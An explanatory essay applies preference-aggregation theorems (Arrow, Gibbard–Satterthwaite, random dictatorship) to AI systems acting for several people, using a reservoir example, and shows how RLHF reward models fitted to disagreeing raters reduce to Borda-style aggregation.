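# Whose values should an AI system serve? What theorems on preference aggregation imply when people disagree about facts and values

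## The question and the terms it needs

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into a single preference or choice for the group. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, goes back to the voting methods that Condorcet and Borda defended in eighteenth-century France. It took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which of all possible methods could meet a short list of plausible requirements. The same mathematics is also relevant to machines that act for more than one person. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine individuals, companies or states that jointly build or buy an "agent" (a robot, a corporation, a web-based AI system) and must decide how much it will prioritize each of them.

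Suppose Ada and Ben own a reservoir, and an AI system controls its gates. A storm may be coming. If the system releases water now, a storm will refill the reservoir without doing damage, but the fields will go dry if no storm comes. If it holds the water, the fields will do well if no storm comes, but a storm will flood the valley. Ada tells the system to release the water, while Ben tells it to hold.

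Those two instructions leave out why the owners disagree. Ben may think a storm is unlikely, or he may farm the hillside, where a drought does more damage than a flood. A better forecast could end a disagreement about the weather, but not one about how bad a flood is compared with a drought.

Ada and Ben are the system's principals, the people it exists to act for. Stakeholders are a larger group that includes anyone whose preferences might count in what the system does. For example, a family that camps below the dam has a stake in how the gates are operated, even if no one gives it a say.

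### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists set out a problem like this as a table of acts against states. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that this format has been standard since Leonard Savage's work of 1954. A state is a way the world might be, and exactly one state is true. Here the states are storm and no storm. An outcome is a result that people care about. Here the outcomes are harvest (wet fields and a dry valley), drought and flood. An act is an option that yields an outcome in each state. Here the acts are release, which yields harvest in a storm and drought otherwise, and hold, which yields flood in a storm and harvest otherwise.

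A person's belief, or prior when no new evidence has yet come in, consists of that person's probabilities for the states. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents the person's values. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(act) = P(storm) × u(outcome in a storm) + P(no storm) × u(outcome without one)

| Person | P(storm) | u(harvest) | u(drought) | u(flood) | EU(release) | EU(hold) |
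|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 76 | 60 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Ben's belief, Ada's values | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 68 | 80 |
| Ada's belief, Ben's values | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 80 |

For Ada, release scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 and hold scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60. The last two rows describe hypothetical people who would choose "hold", as Ben does. One shares Ada's values but thinks the storm is less likely, and the other shares her forecast but dreads drought more. So when Ada says "release" and Ben says "hold", they could disagree about facts, values, or both, as they do here.

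Ada and Ben have each stated one comparison so far, whereas a preference ordering covers every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a preference ordering as complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. An incomplete preference leaves some pairs unranked, which is different from considering them equally good.

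### Where the numbers come from

People do not walk around with utilities of 60. They rank options, and two theorems explain when a ranking amounts to having such numbers.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts, as in roulette. They assumed that a person's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. They added a continuity condition, under which some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is as good as one in between, and an independence condition, under which mixing the same third lottery into two others in the same proportions never changes their order. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some utility function. That function can also be measured from the person's preferences. For example, if Ada is indifferent between drought for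 sure and a lottery that gives harvest with probability 0.6 and flood with probability 0.4, and we set the utility of harvest at 100 and flood at 0, then the utility of drought must be 60.

The choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how Ada's expected utilities rank the lotteries. Ada's 60 for drought and Ben's 50 for flood are therefore on separate scales, and the theorem provides no way to compare them.

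Savage's theorem covers cases like Ada and Ben's, where no agreed probability of a storm is given. Savage started from preferences over acts described without probabilities. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, using a probability for the states and a utility for the outcomes. The preferences determine the probability uniquely, and the utility up to the choice of zero and unit. Roughly, if Ada is indifferent between winning a prize if there is a storm and winning it by drawing a red ball from an urn with 40 red balls in 100, Ada is acting on a storm probability of 0.4.

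Economists call the roulette case "risk" and the horse-race case, where bettors supply their own odds, "uncertainty". Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that everyone uses the same probabilities under risk, while under uncertainty the probabilities typically vary from person to person. Savage's theorem makes uncertainty look like risk for each person taken alone, but it doesn't make different people's probabilities agree.

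It can also help the gate controller, but only if an outcome is worth the same to the person whichever state it occurs in. Under that assumption, a long enough series of choices can separate belief from value, which two bare instructions cannot do. Suppose the assumption fails. Ada thinks there is a 50% chance of a storm, and every outcome is worth 0.8 times its listed utility to her in a storm and 1.2 times without one. Release now comes to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 72 = 76, and hold to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 120 = 60. These totals are the same as before, and they would match for every other act one could offer her, so no choice among acts would reveal whether the system was dealing with this Ada or the earlier one. Utility that varies with the state in this way is called state-dependent. The economist Philippe Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, treats this as a real dilemma, because the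 assumption needed to determine a person's probabilities also rules out ordinary cases, such as money having a different value to someone who lives and someone who dies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* set out a more philosophical doubt, that a person's choices could satisfy Savage's axioms yet have little to do with what that person actually believes and wants. The notes tentatively favour taking the derived probabilities and utilities at face value, as the best explanation of the choices.

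### Rules for groups, and unanimity

A profile is the list of all the individuals' preferences. An aggregation rule is a function from profiles to a group preference or a group choice. The rule is the whole table of inputs and outputs, regardless of how anyone computes it. Two people who rank three options without ties can produce 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, and there are 6³⁶ ways, about 10²⁸, to assign one of the six rankings to each profile. Nobody can check them one by one, so theorists state general requirements and work out which rules meet them.

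The requirement with the widest support is the Pareto condition, that the group respect unanimous preferences. It has three forms.

- Weak: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Strong: if at least one person strictly prefers an option and nobody has the opposite preference, the group strictly prefers it.
- Indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

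The weak form applies if we add a third act, holding the water with the irrigation pumps off, which yields a flood in a storm and a drought otherwise. Its expected utility is 36 for Ada and 10 for Ben. Each owner's expected utility is higher for both release and hold, so the group must rank the third act last. The strong form applies if Ada wants the dam's warning light to be amber and Ben does not care about its color. The group must then prefer amber. Names for these conditions vary. Mongin and Pivato call the amber-light condition "Strict Pareto", and Mongin (2016) counts respect for unanimous indifference as part of the strong version.

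The Pareto condition does not bear on the original question of whether to release or hold, because the owners disagree. The theorems show how much this modest-looking condition excludes once it applies to every act the owners could compare.

### One profile or many

Some theorems, including Arrow's, concern how a rule behaves across many profiles. Arrow's conditions apply to every profile the rule could receive, and one of them links the group's rankings at two different profiles. His theorem states that, for three or more options, only a dictatorial rule meets all the conditions besides non-dictatorship. It is therefore a result about procedures, and it matters to someone who must fix a method before knowing who will use it or what they will want.

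Other theorems take one profile as given and work out which group preferences are compatible with it. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, studied how to merge Savage-style preferences in this way. A single-profile theorem is closer to the position of Ada and Ben, whose preferences are given. It doesn't imply anything about what the system should do if Ben changed his mind. It also needs enough disagreement within the one profile. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, prove versions of Arrow's result for a single profile, but they have to assume that the preferences in it are diverse, whereas Arrow could draw on all the profiles that might have occurred.

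An Arrovian dictator is one fixed individual whose strict preferences become the group's at every profile. The term describes a position in a function and doesn't imply force, bad intent or knowledge of holding the position. If the gate controller follows Ada's ranking and consults Ben only where Ada is indifferent, Ada is an Arrovian dictator, even if Ben is happy with the results.

An autocrat at a given profile is an individual whose belief and utility function are also the group's. Mongin calls this individual an "overall dictator", and also defines a probability dictator, who supplies only the belief, and a utility dictator, who supplies only the utility function. An autocrat can have much less power than Arrow's dictator, because a different individual may be the autocrat at another profile. Suppose a third owner, Cleo, puts the probability of the storm at 0.3, and the system adopts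 the belief and utilities of whichever owner has the middle forecast. Today that is Cleo, but if Ada's forecast fell from 0.4 to 0.25, it would be Ada. Every profile therefore has an autocrat, though no owner is a dictator in Arrow's sense. At any given profile, the values of the other two owners still have no effect on which acts the system prefers.

### Before and after the storm

An ex ante evaluation of an act uses the utility each person expects from it beforehand, calculated from that person's own probabilities and utilities. Ada's 76 for release and Ben's 20 are ex ante figures.

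Ex post evaluation starts from how things turn out for each person in each state, then weights the states using a single group belief about how likely each one is. In a storm, release brings a harvest and hold brings a flood, and Ben is better off with the harvest however likely he thought a storm was.

A group whose members assign the same probabilities can meet both standards. John Harsanyi's theorem covers this case, and under it the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that the two standards conflict when probabilities differ, and that the impossibility results for people who differ in both beliefs and values reflect this conflict.

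Ada and Ben can reasonably want three things of their system. They want it to be rational, which in the demanding sense means acting on one belief and one utility function, and in a looser sense means having a complete and transitive ranking. They also want it to respect whatever they agree on and to give each of them some influence. Any two of these are easy to get, even with the demanding sense of rationality. If Ada decides everything, the system is rational and never goes against a strict preference they share, but Ben has no influence. If it averages their probabilities and, separately, their utilities, it is rational and both have influence, but it may override something they agree on. If it adds up each owner's own expected utility, on some chosen scale, it respects their agreements and both have influence, but its ranking of acts need not fit any single belief and utility function.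 The open question is when all three are possible together, and which has to be given up when they are not.

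## Why rules based on rankings lead to a dictator

Suppose Cleo joins Ada and Ben as a third owner of the reservoir, and the gates can also release half the water. The owners rank the options like this:

| Owner | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | release | half | hold |
| Ben | hold | release | half |
| Cleo | half | hold | release |

Ben puts half last because he thinks it would leave too little water for a dry spell and too little room for a storm.

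The AI system could compare the options two at a time and side with the majority. Ada and Ben prefer release to half, Ada and Cleo prefer half to hold, and Ben and Cleo prefer hold to release. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each owner's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the system picks, two of the three owners would both prefer one particular alternative to it. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

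A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the comparisons. If the system compares release with half, and then the winner with hold, it will hold the water. If it compares half with hold first, it will release the water.

Perhaps another voting method would do better. Arrow's theorem limits what any of them can achieve.

### Arrow's theorem

The theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on an aggregation rule:

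- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete and transitive rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. If nobody's preference between those two changes from one profile to another, neither does the group's.
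- Non-dictatorship: nobody is an Arrovian dictator.

No rule meets all five. Put the other way round, any rule that meets the first four has an Arrovian dictator.

Majority voting meets weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, but the cycle violates social ordering. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) describes a proof by the economist Massimo D'Antoni that extends this result to every rule that meets the same three conditions. With three options and no ties, the three pairwise comparisons can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. D'Antoni proved that any such rule must produce one of the two cycles at some profile.

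### The proof

The classic proof uses coalitions, which are sets of one or more people, up to the whole group. A coalition is decisive for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever anyone else prefers. We first show that a coalition that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. We then show that we can keep shrinking a decisive coalition until it contains one person.

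Suppose Ada has a weak kind of power, in that the group ranks release above half whenever she does and everyone else has the opposite preference. Now consider any profile in which Ada prefers release to hold. By independence, the group's ranking of release and hold depends only on people's preferences between those two, so we can move half in everyone's ranking without affecting it. We place half between release and hold in Ada's ranking, and at the top of everyone else's.

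The group ranks release above half, because this is the case we assumed. It ranks half above hold, because everyone does. It therefore ranks release above hold by transitivity. We never used the other owners' preferences between release and hold, so Ada is decisive for that pair.

We can also move release instead of half. In any profile where Ada prefers hold to half, we place release between them in Ada's ranking and at the bottom of everyone else's. The group ranks hold above release because everyone does, and release above half by assumption. It therefore ranks hold above half, so Ada is decisive for hold over half. Repeating these two moves makes Ada decisive for every pair, including pairs that involve further options. The same argument applies to a coalition that votes together.

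Next, suppose Ada and Cleo are decisive together. In the profile that produced the cycle, both prefer half to hold, so the group does too. How does the group rank release and hold?

- If it ranks release above hold, Ada has prevailed alone, because Ben and Cleo both prefer hold. By independence, Ada will prevail on this pair whenever the other two disagree, and by the previous step Ada is decisive for every pair.
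- If it doesn't, it ranks hold at least as high as release. Since it ranks half above hold, it must also rank half above release. Only Cleo has that preference, so Cleo is decisive for every pair.

Either way, one of the two is decisive alone. The same argument works for any larger decisive coalition if we split it into two parts and give one part Ada's ranking, the other Cleo's, and everyone outside the coalition Ben's.

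We start with the whole group, which is decisive by weak Pareto. We split it, keep the decisive part, and repeat. With a finite number of people, this ends with one person whose strict preferences always become the group's. With infinitely many people, it might never end, which is why the theorem needs a finite group.

### Voters who gain by misreporting

So far the rankings have been given. A real system has to get them from people, who may do better by submitting false ones.

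The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. It also appears in the theory of how language models learn from human comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four options, where first place earns four points and last place earns one. The first voter ranks the options A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points, against 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 for A. But the first voter can make A win by falsely ranking B last. If they submit A, C, D, B, then B falls to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 points, while A still has 10.

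When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that he had intended the method for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended it in the fifteenth century for electing Holy Roman Emperors, wanted the voters to swear oaths first.

The example also violates independence, because the group's ranking of A and B flipped even though nobody changed their mind about which they preferred. The political scientist Iain McLean has defended the independence condition by arguing that voters can grossly manipulate methods that lack it.

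Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the problem extends well beyond Borda's method. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use people's rankings to select one option without using chance. If such a rule is strategy-proof and has at least three possible outcomes, it has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among those outcomes.

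Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a more general theorem about game forms, which are procedures in which people's chosen actions together determine the outcome. If three or more outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, someone's best action will sometimes depend on what they expect the others to do. Replacing the ballots with grades, sliders or several rounds of questions doesn't prevent this.

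### Letting chance decide

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) studies procedures in which the ballots determine each option's probability of being chosen and a random device then makes the choice. Such a procedure is strategy-proof if a voter can never raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utility function fits their true ranking.

Some procedures pass this test. One draws a ballot at random and chooses its top option. Another draws two options at random and lets the majority decide between them. Gibbard called these examples unattractive, then proved that every strategy-proof procedure is much like them. Every such procedure is a random mixture of procedures in which only one person's ballot can matter and procedures that can select only from a fixed pair of options.

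Efficiency rules out the fixed pairs because everyone might prefer some third option to both members of a pair, and an efficient procedure would then have to give both zero probability. If there are at least three options and no ties in the rankings, only random dictatorships remain. Each person has a fixed chance of becoming the dictator for that decision, and the dictator's favourite wins. Lederer (2025) points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that everyone's chance must be the same if the procedure must also treat everyone equally.

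Random dictatorships leave no room for compromise. Suppose Ben warms to the half release, and he and Ada are deciding without Cleo:

| Owner | Release | Half | Hold | Expected utility of a coin flip between favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Ben | 0 | 90 | 100 | 50 |

Each of them values half at 90 and the coin flip at only 50, yet half can't be selected because it is nobody's favourite. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a more extreme case, in which a thousand voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. A random dictatorship will never select that second choice.

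The coin flip is still efficient ex post, since neither release nor hold is worse for both owners than some other option. Gibbard also considered the ex ante standard, under which no other lottery may be better for everyone before the draw. Any lottery that gives more than one person a chance of being the dictator can fail this standard. For example, suppose Ada has a 30% chance, all the others share an opposing favourite, and a compromise is worth a little over 30 to Ada and a little over 70 to each of the others. Everyone would prefer getting the compromise for certain to the lottery. Gibbard concluded that only an outright dictatorship is both strategy-proof and efficient ex ante.

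Asking people for utilities instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem, even though utilities show whether a second choice is worth 90 or 10. In an unpublished paper of 1980, Aanund Hylland proved that even when people report utilities, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof procedures that always select a unanimous favourite. Dutta, Peters and Sen gave a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, and in an erratum (2008) they repaired a step in which they had swapped two limits without justification.

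The proof relies on people who find their second choice almost as good as their first. If utilities run from 0 to 1 in steps of a fixed size, a strategy-proof procedure can give a compromise option a small chance of being chosen. In an example with two people and three options, where both people rate the compromise at 0.5 or more, that chance is at most 20% with steps of one quarter and about 11% with steps of one eighth. The limit approaches zero as the steps shrink.

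Lederer required strategy-proofness only for people with certain utility functions. If everyone values their favourite far above the rest, a procedure can meet this weaker requirement and still be certain to select an option that all but a few people put first. If people may value their top two options almost equally, no efficient procedure that meets it can give an option a probability much greater than the share of people who put it first. The weaker requirement therefore helps least when people would most readily accept their second choice.

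Relaxing efficiency doesn't help much either, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) found in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. If a strategy-proof procedure chooses among ten options and gives at most a 1% chance to any option that is worse for everyone than some other option, it must amount to following a random dictatorship at least 90% of the time. They also proved that, with ten options, no strategy-proof procedure can guarantee more than a 20% chance to an option that beats every other in a majority vote. Letting the procedure return a set of options instead of one doesn't help, because *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the random dictatorship result to that case.

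### Must an AI system meet these conditions?

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments, so a designer can reject any of them, though each has something to be said for it.

An AI system doesn't always need to rank every option. In an example from Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, an assistant helping a family plan a vacation only has to settle on one plan. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that select a single option, so giving up the ranking doesn't remove the problem of manipulation. Arrow later defended transitivity on the grounds that it makes a choice independent of the path to it. This matters for a system that works through a long series of comparisons, because if the preferences form a cycle, the order of the comparisons determines the result.

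A milder relaxation requires transitivity for strict preferences but not for indifference. Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule meeting the remaining conditions is then an oligarchy. The group has a strict preference whenever all the oligarchs share it, and never has one that goes against any oligarch's strict preference. If all three owners are oligarchs, each has a veto, so the gate controller must treat release, half and hold as tied in the profile that produced the cycle. The rule avoids a single dictator but gives the controller no basis for choosing among the three options.

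Weak Pareto can also conflict with individual rights. The economist Amartya Sen showed this with a story about a controversial book and two people, Prude and Lewd. Stanford's *Aggregation* applies the story to content moderation. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each person decides whether they themselves read the book, nobody reading it beats Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so weak Pareto completes a cycle. A system that lets users control what they see may therefore have to override a preference all its users share, because some of them care about what other people see.

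A rule needs an unrestricted domain only if its users could have any possible preferences. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about getting a bigger slice, the rule doesn't need to cover preferences for a smaller one.

The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences. The options lie along a line, and each person has a favourite and likes the options less and less in either direction away from it. Half lies between hold and release in the amount of water released, so Ben's original ranking, which put half last, wasn't single-peaked. If Ben ranks the options hold, half, release instead, the majority prefers half to both alternatives and hold to release, and the cycle disappears. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences along one line, majority voting always yields a ranking. The favourite of the median voter, here Cleo,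 comes first in that ranking.

Choosing the median is also strategy-proof here. Suppose the owners each name a percentage of the water to release, and Ben says 10, Cleo 50 and Ada 80. The median is 50. Ada can't raise it by saying 100, and would lower it by saying anything under 50. If there are only two owners, they can add a fixed "phantom" vote, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced. With a phantom vote at 50, Ada and Ben get 50 if their figures lie on opposite sides of it, and otherwise get the figure closer to 50.

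This works well for a gate with one adjustable setting, but it is less promising for a general-purpose assistant, whose answers differ in accuracy, tone, length and risk. When options vary in two or more dimensions, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a suitable series of votes can then reach almost any outcome. Discussion might help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. But a designer can't count on that, and typical proofs of Arrow-style theorems need only three options that people might rank in any order.

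The exclusion of strength of preference is the hardest to defend. Arrow left it out deliberately, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The independence condition also excludes any hints of strength in the rankings themselves. If Ada puts five options between release and hold, and Ben puts none between them, that may be a sign that Ada cares more. Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker independence condition that lets a rule count the options in between, and the Borda count satisfies it. But that number depends on which options are listed, so someone could make Ada's preference look stronger just by adding slight variants of the half release.

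Grades are another source of information. Suppose each owner grades every option from "excellent" to "terrible", and the system ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of three or more people, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem didn't cover this kind of voting. But the rule relies on the grades meaning roughly the same thing to everyone. If Ben might call "good" what Ada calls "poor", the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

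Sen found that the impossibility remains even when we know the strength of each person's preferences, unless we can also compare those strengths between people. With such comparisons, weighted sums of utilities and many other rules become available. An AI system that can ask people how much they care has no good reason to ignore their answers, but it needs a common scale for them and some reason to expect honesty.

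### What the theorems leave open

Arrow's theorem rules out a combination of conditions, but it does not show that some person must rule. In practice, people keep the condition that there be no dictator and give up one of the others. Majority voting can produce cycles and the Borda count violates independence, but neither has a dictator.

An Arrovian dictator also doesn't necessarily have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, an extreme conformist who sits on a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever is nearest. Zelig is always in the majority, and so meets the definition of a dictator under majority voting while only ever following someone else. This can happen because Zelig's habits restrict the possible profiles. If every profile is possible, an Arrovian dictator sometimes prevails against everybody else, which looks much more like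 real power.

A random dictatorship is even further from rule by one person. If the gate controller draws one owner's name for each decision, with equal chances, each owner will decide about a third of the time. The objection is that this method ignores compromises and will sometimes choose an owner's reckless favourite option.

The results on manipulation also use a strict standard. Gibbard counts a procedure as manipulable if one person could gain by misreporting in even one logically possible situation. In the Borda example, the first voter had to know roughly how the others would vote, and the others could have retaliated by putting A last. The theorems don't show how often people will have the knowledge or the desire to misreport.

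Arrow's conditions are also all-or-nothing, since a rule fails a condition if it violates it for even one possible set of rankings. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, instead measured how badly five voting rules violate the conditions on real ballots from 1,070 local elections in Scotland. For independence, they removed each candidate in turn and measured how much the ranking of the others changed. They also extended unanimity to measure how far each result respected majority preferences. The Borda count consistently did best on both measures. However, the voters filled in those ballots for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates and transfers their votes. Under Borda, they might have ranked the candidates differently and less honestly.

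## How training on human comparisons combines people's rankings

The Borda count also arises, without anyone having chosen it, when developers train a language model on people's judgments of its answers.

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. This teaches it to write, but not which answers people want. The standard method for the next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

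1. Raters read a prompt and two answers to it, and choose the answer they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score, its reward.
3. They adjust the language model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

The second step needs an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. Developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

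P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

A rater has a 50% chance of preferring a response if both responses have equal rewards, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Developers then use maximum likelihood to find the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

In the third step, developers train the model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where a larger β gives reward more weight relative to the penalty. A small lead in reward can therefore become a large lead in probability. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model's probabilities to the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

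*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) points out that this procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. That may be reasonable if the raters are all trying to judge the same thing. But if they want different things, fitting a single reward to their comparisons settles the conflict between them and so aggregates their preferences.

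### One reward for raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. All raters report their preferences honestly, and the developers ask about each pair equally often.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
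| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Only differences in reward matter, so we can set A's reward to 0. B gets the highest reward, and the reward model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, although a majority prefers A.

This happens because one set of rewards has to fit all three pairs. Every rater prefers B to C, so B's reward needs to be far above C's. Only 60% prefer A to C, so A's reward should be only slightly above C's, which puts it below B's. Training the model on these rewards with β = 10 then multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 21.

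The same reasoning works for any number of answers, as long as the model can give each answer its own reward. Calculus shows that the fit is best when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. For A, the model predicts 42% against B and 78% against C, which average to the observed 60%. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rates, so the rewards put the answers in the same order as their average win rates. Those averages are equivalent to Borda scores, because Borda points count how many options an option beats in each voter's ranking.

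Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results contained the equality between predicted and observed averages, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* and used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is.

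Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and the other 20% each gain 20, showing it raises average utility by 3.2 units. The reward model will still score other content higher, because most users prefer it.

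The same researchers trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons showed which answer was more helpful and half showed which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained only on the comparisons for harm gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one for 4% of the jailbreaks, but a model trained on both halves did so for 25%. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of rewards for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell from 68% to 66%.

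Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also ranks answers by their Borda scores, relative to how likely each answer was before training.

### How the choice of comparisons affects the result

If the developers remove C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Nobody thinks C is better than B, yet its presence decides whether A or B comes first, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

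How often C appears also matters. If A and B are equally common in the comparisons and C makes up less than a fifth of the answers, A comes first. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions won't change this. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a survey of 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The winner of the Borda ranking, out of four possible responses, was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between responses changed the winner.

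Near-copies of an answer cause a similar problem. A language model can word one answer in many ways, and in our example three rewordings of A would be enough to put A ahead of B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so that another rewording makes little difference. The result then depends on how developers choose to measure similarity between answers.

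Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely say they prefer C to B, the average win rates become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so their favourite, A, wins.

Developers can remove this incentive if they know who gave which answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied people whose utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In their setup, the system faces a series of choices between two options, and a separate majority vote on each is strategy-proof. They also proved that a single model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship. But separate votes ignore how much people care about each choice, and the method assumes that developers have chosen the right features.

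Many developers do take a majority vote on each pair, but because they treat the minority's choices as noise. They record only the winner before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A now comes first. The drawback is that a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

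### When the reward model overrides everyone

The Borda count never ranks C above B if every rater prefers B to C. A real reward model can make this mistake because it calculates rewards from features of the answers, so changing the reward of one answer changes the rewards of others.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with an example that needs only one rater. Here is a version with numbers:

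| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Rater's value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The rater's value is half the first feature plus the second. The reward is also a weighted sum of the features, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that separates X from both Y and Z. Z therefore gets a lower reward than Y, although the rater prefers Z.

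When raters disagree about a pair of answers, their disagreement keeps the weights small without anyone having to impose the limit, because a large gap in reward fits one side's choices well and the other's very badly. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model can then rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They also found that better data can help. If the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly, and the two answers in every pair are the same distance apart, then under further assumptions a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences, though it can still go against majorities.

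These failures can matter even though a large group of raters will seldom be unanimous. Some developers compare answers using a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If we treat each principle as a voter, unanimity becomes much more common, and a failure means rewarding an answer that is worse on every principle.

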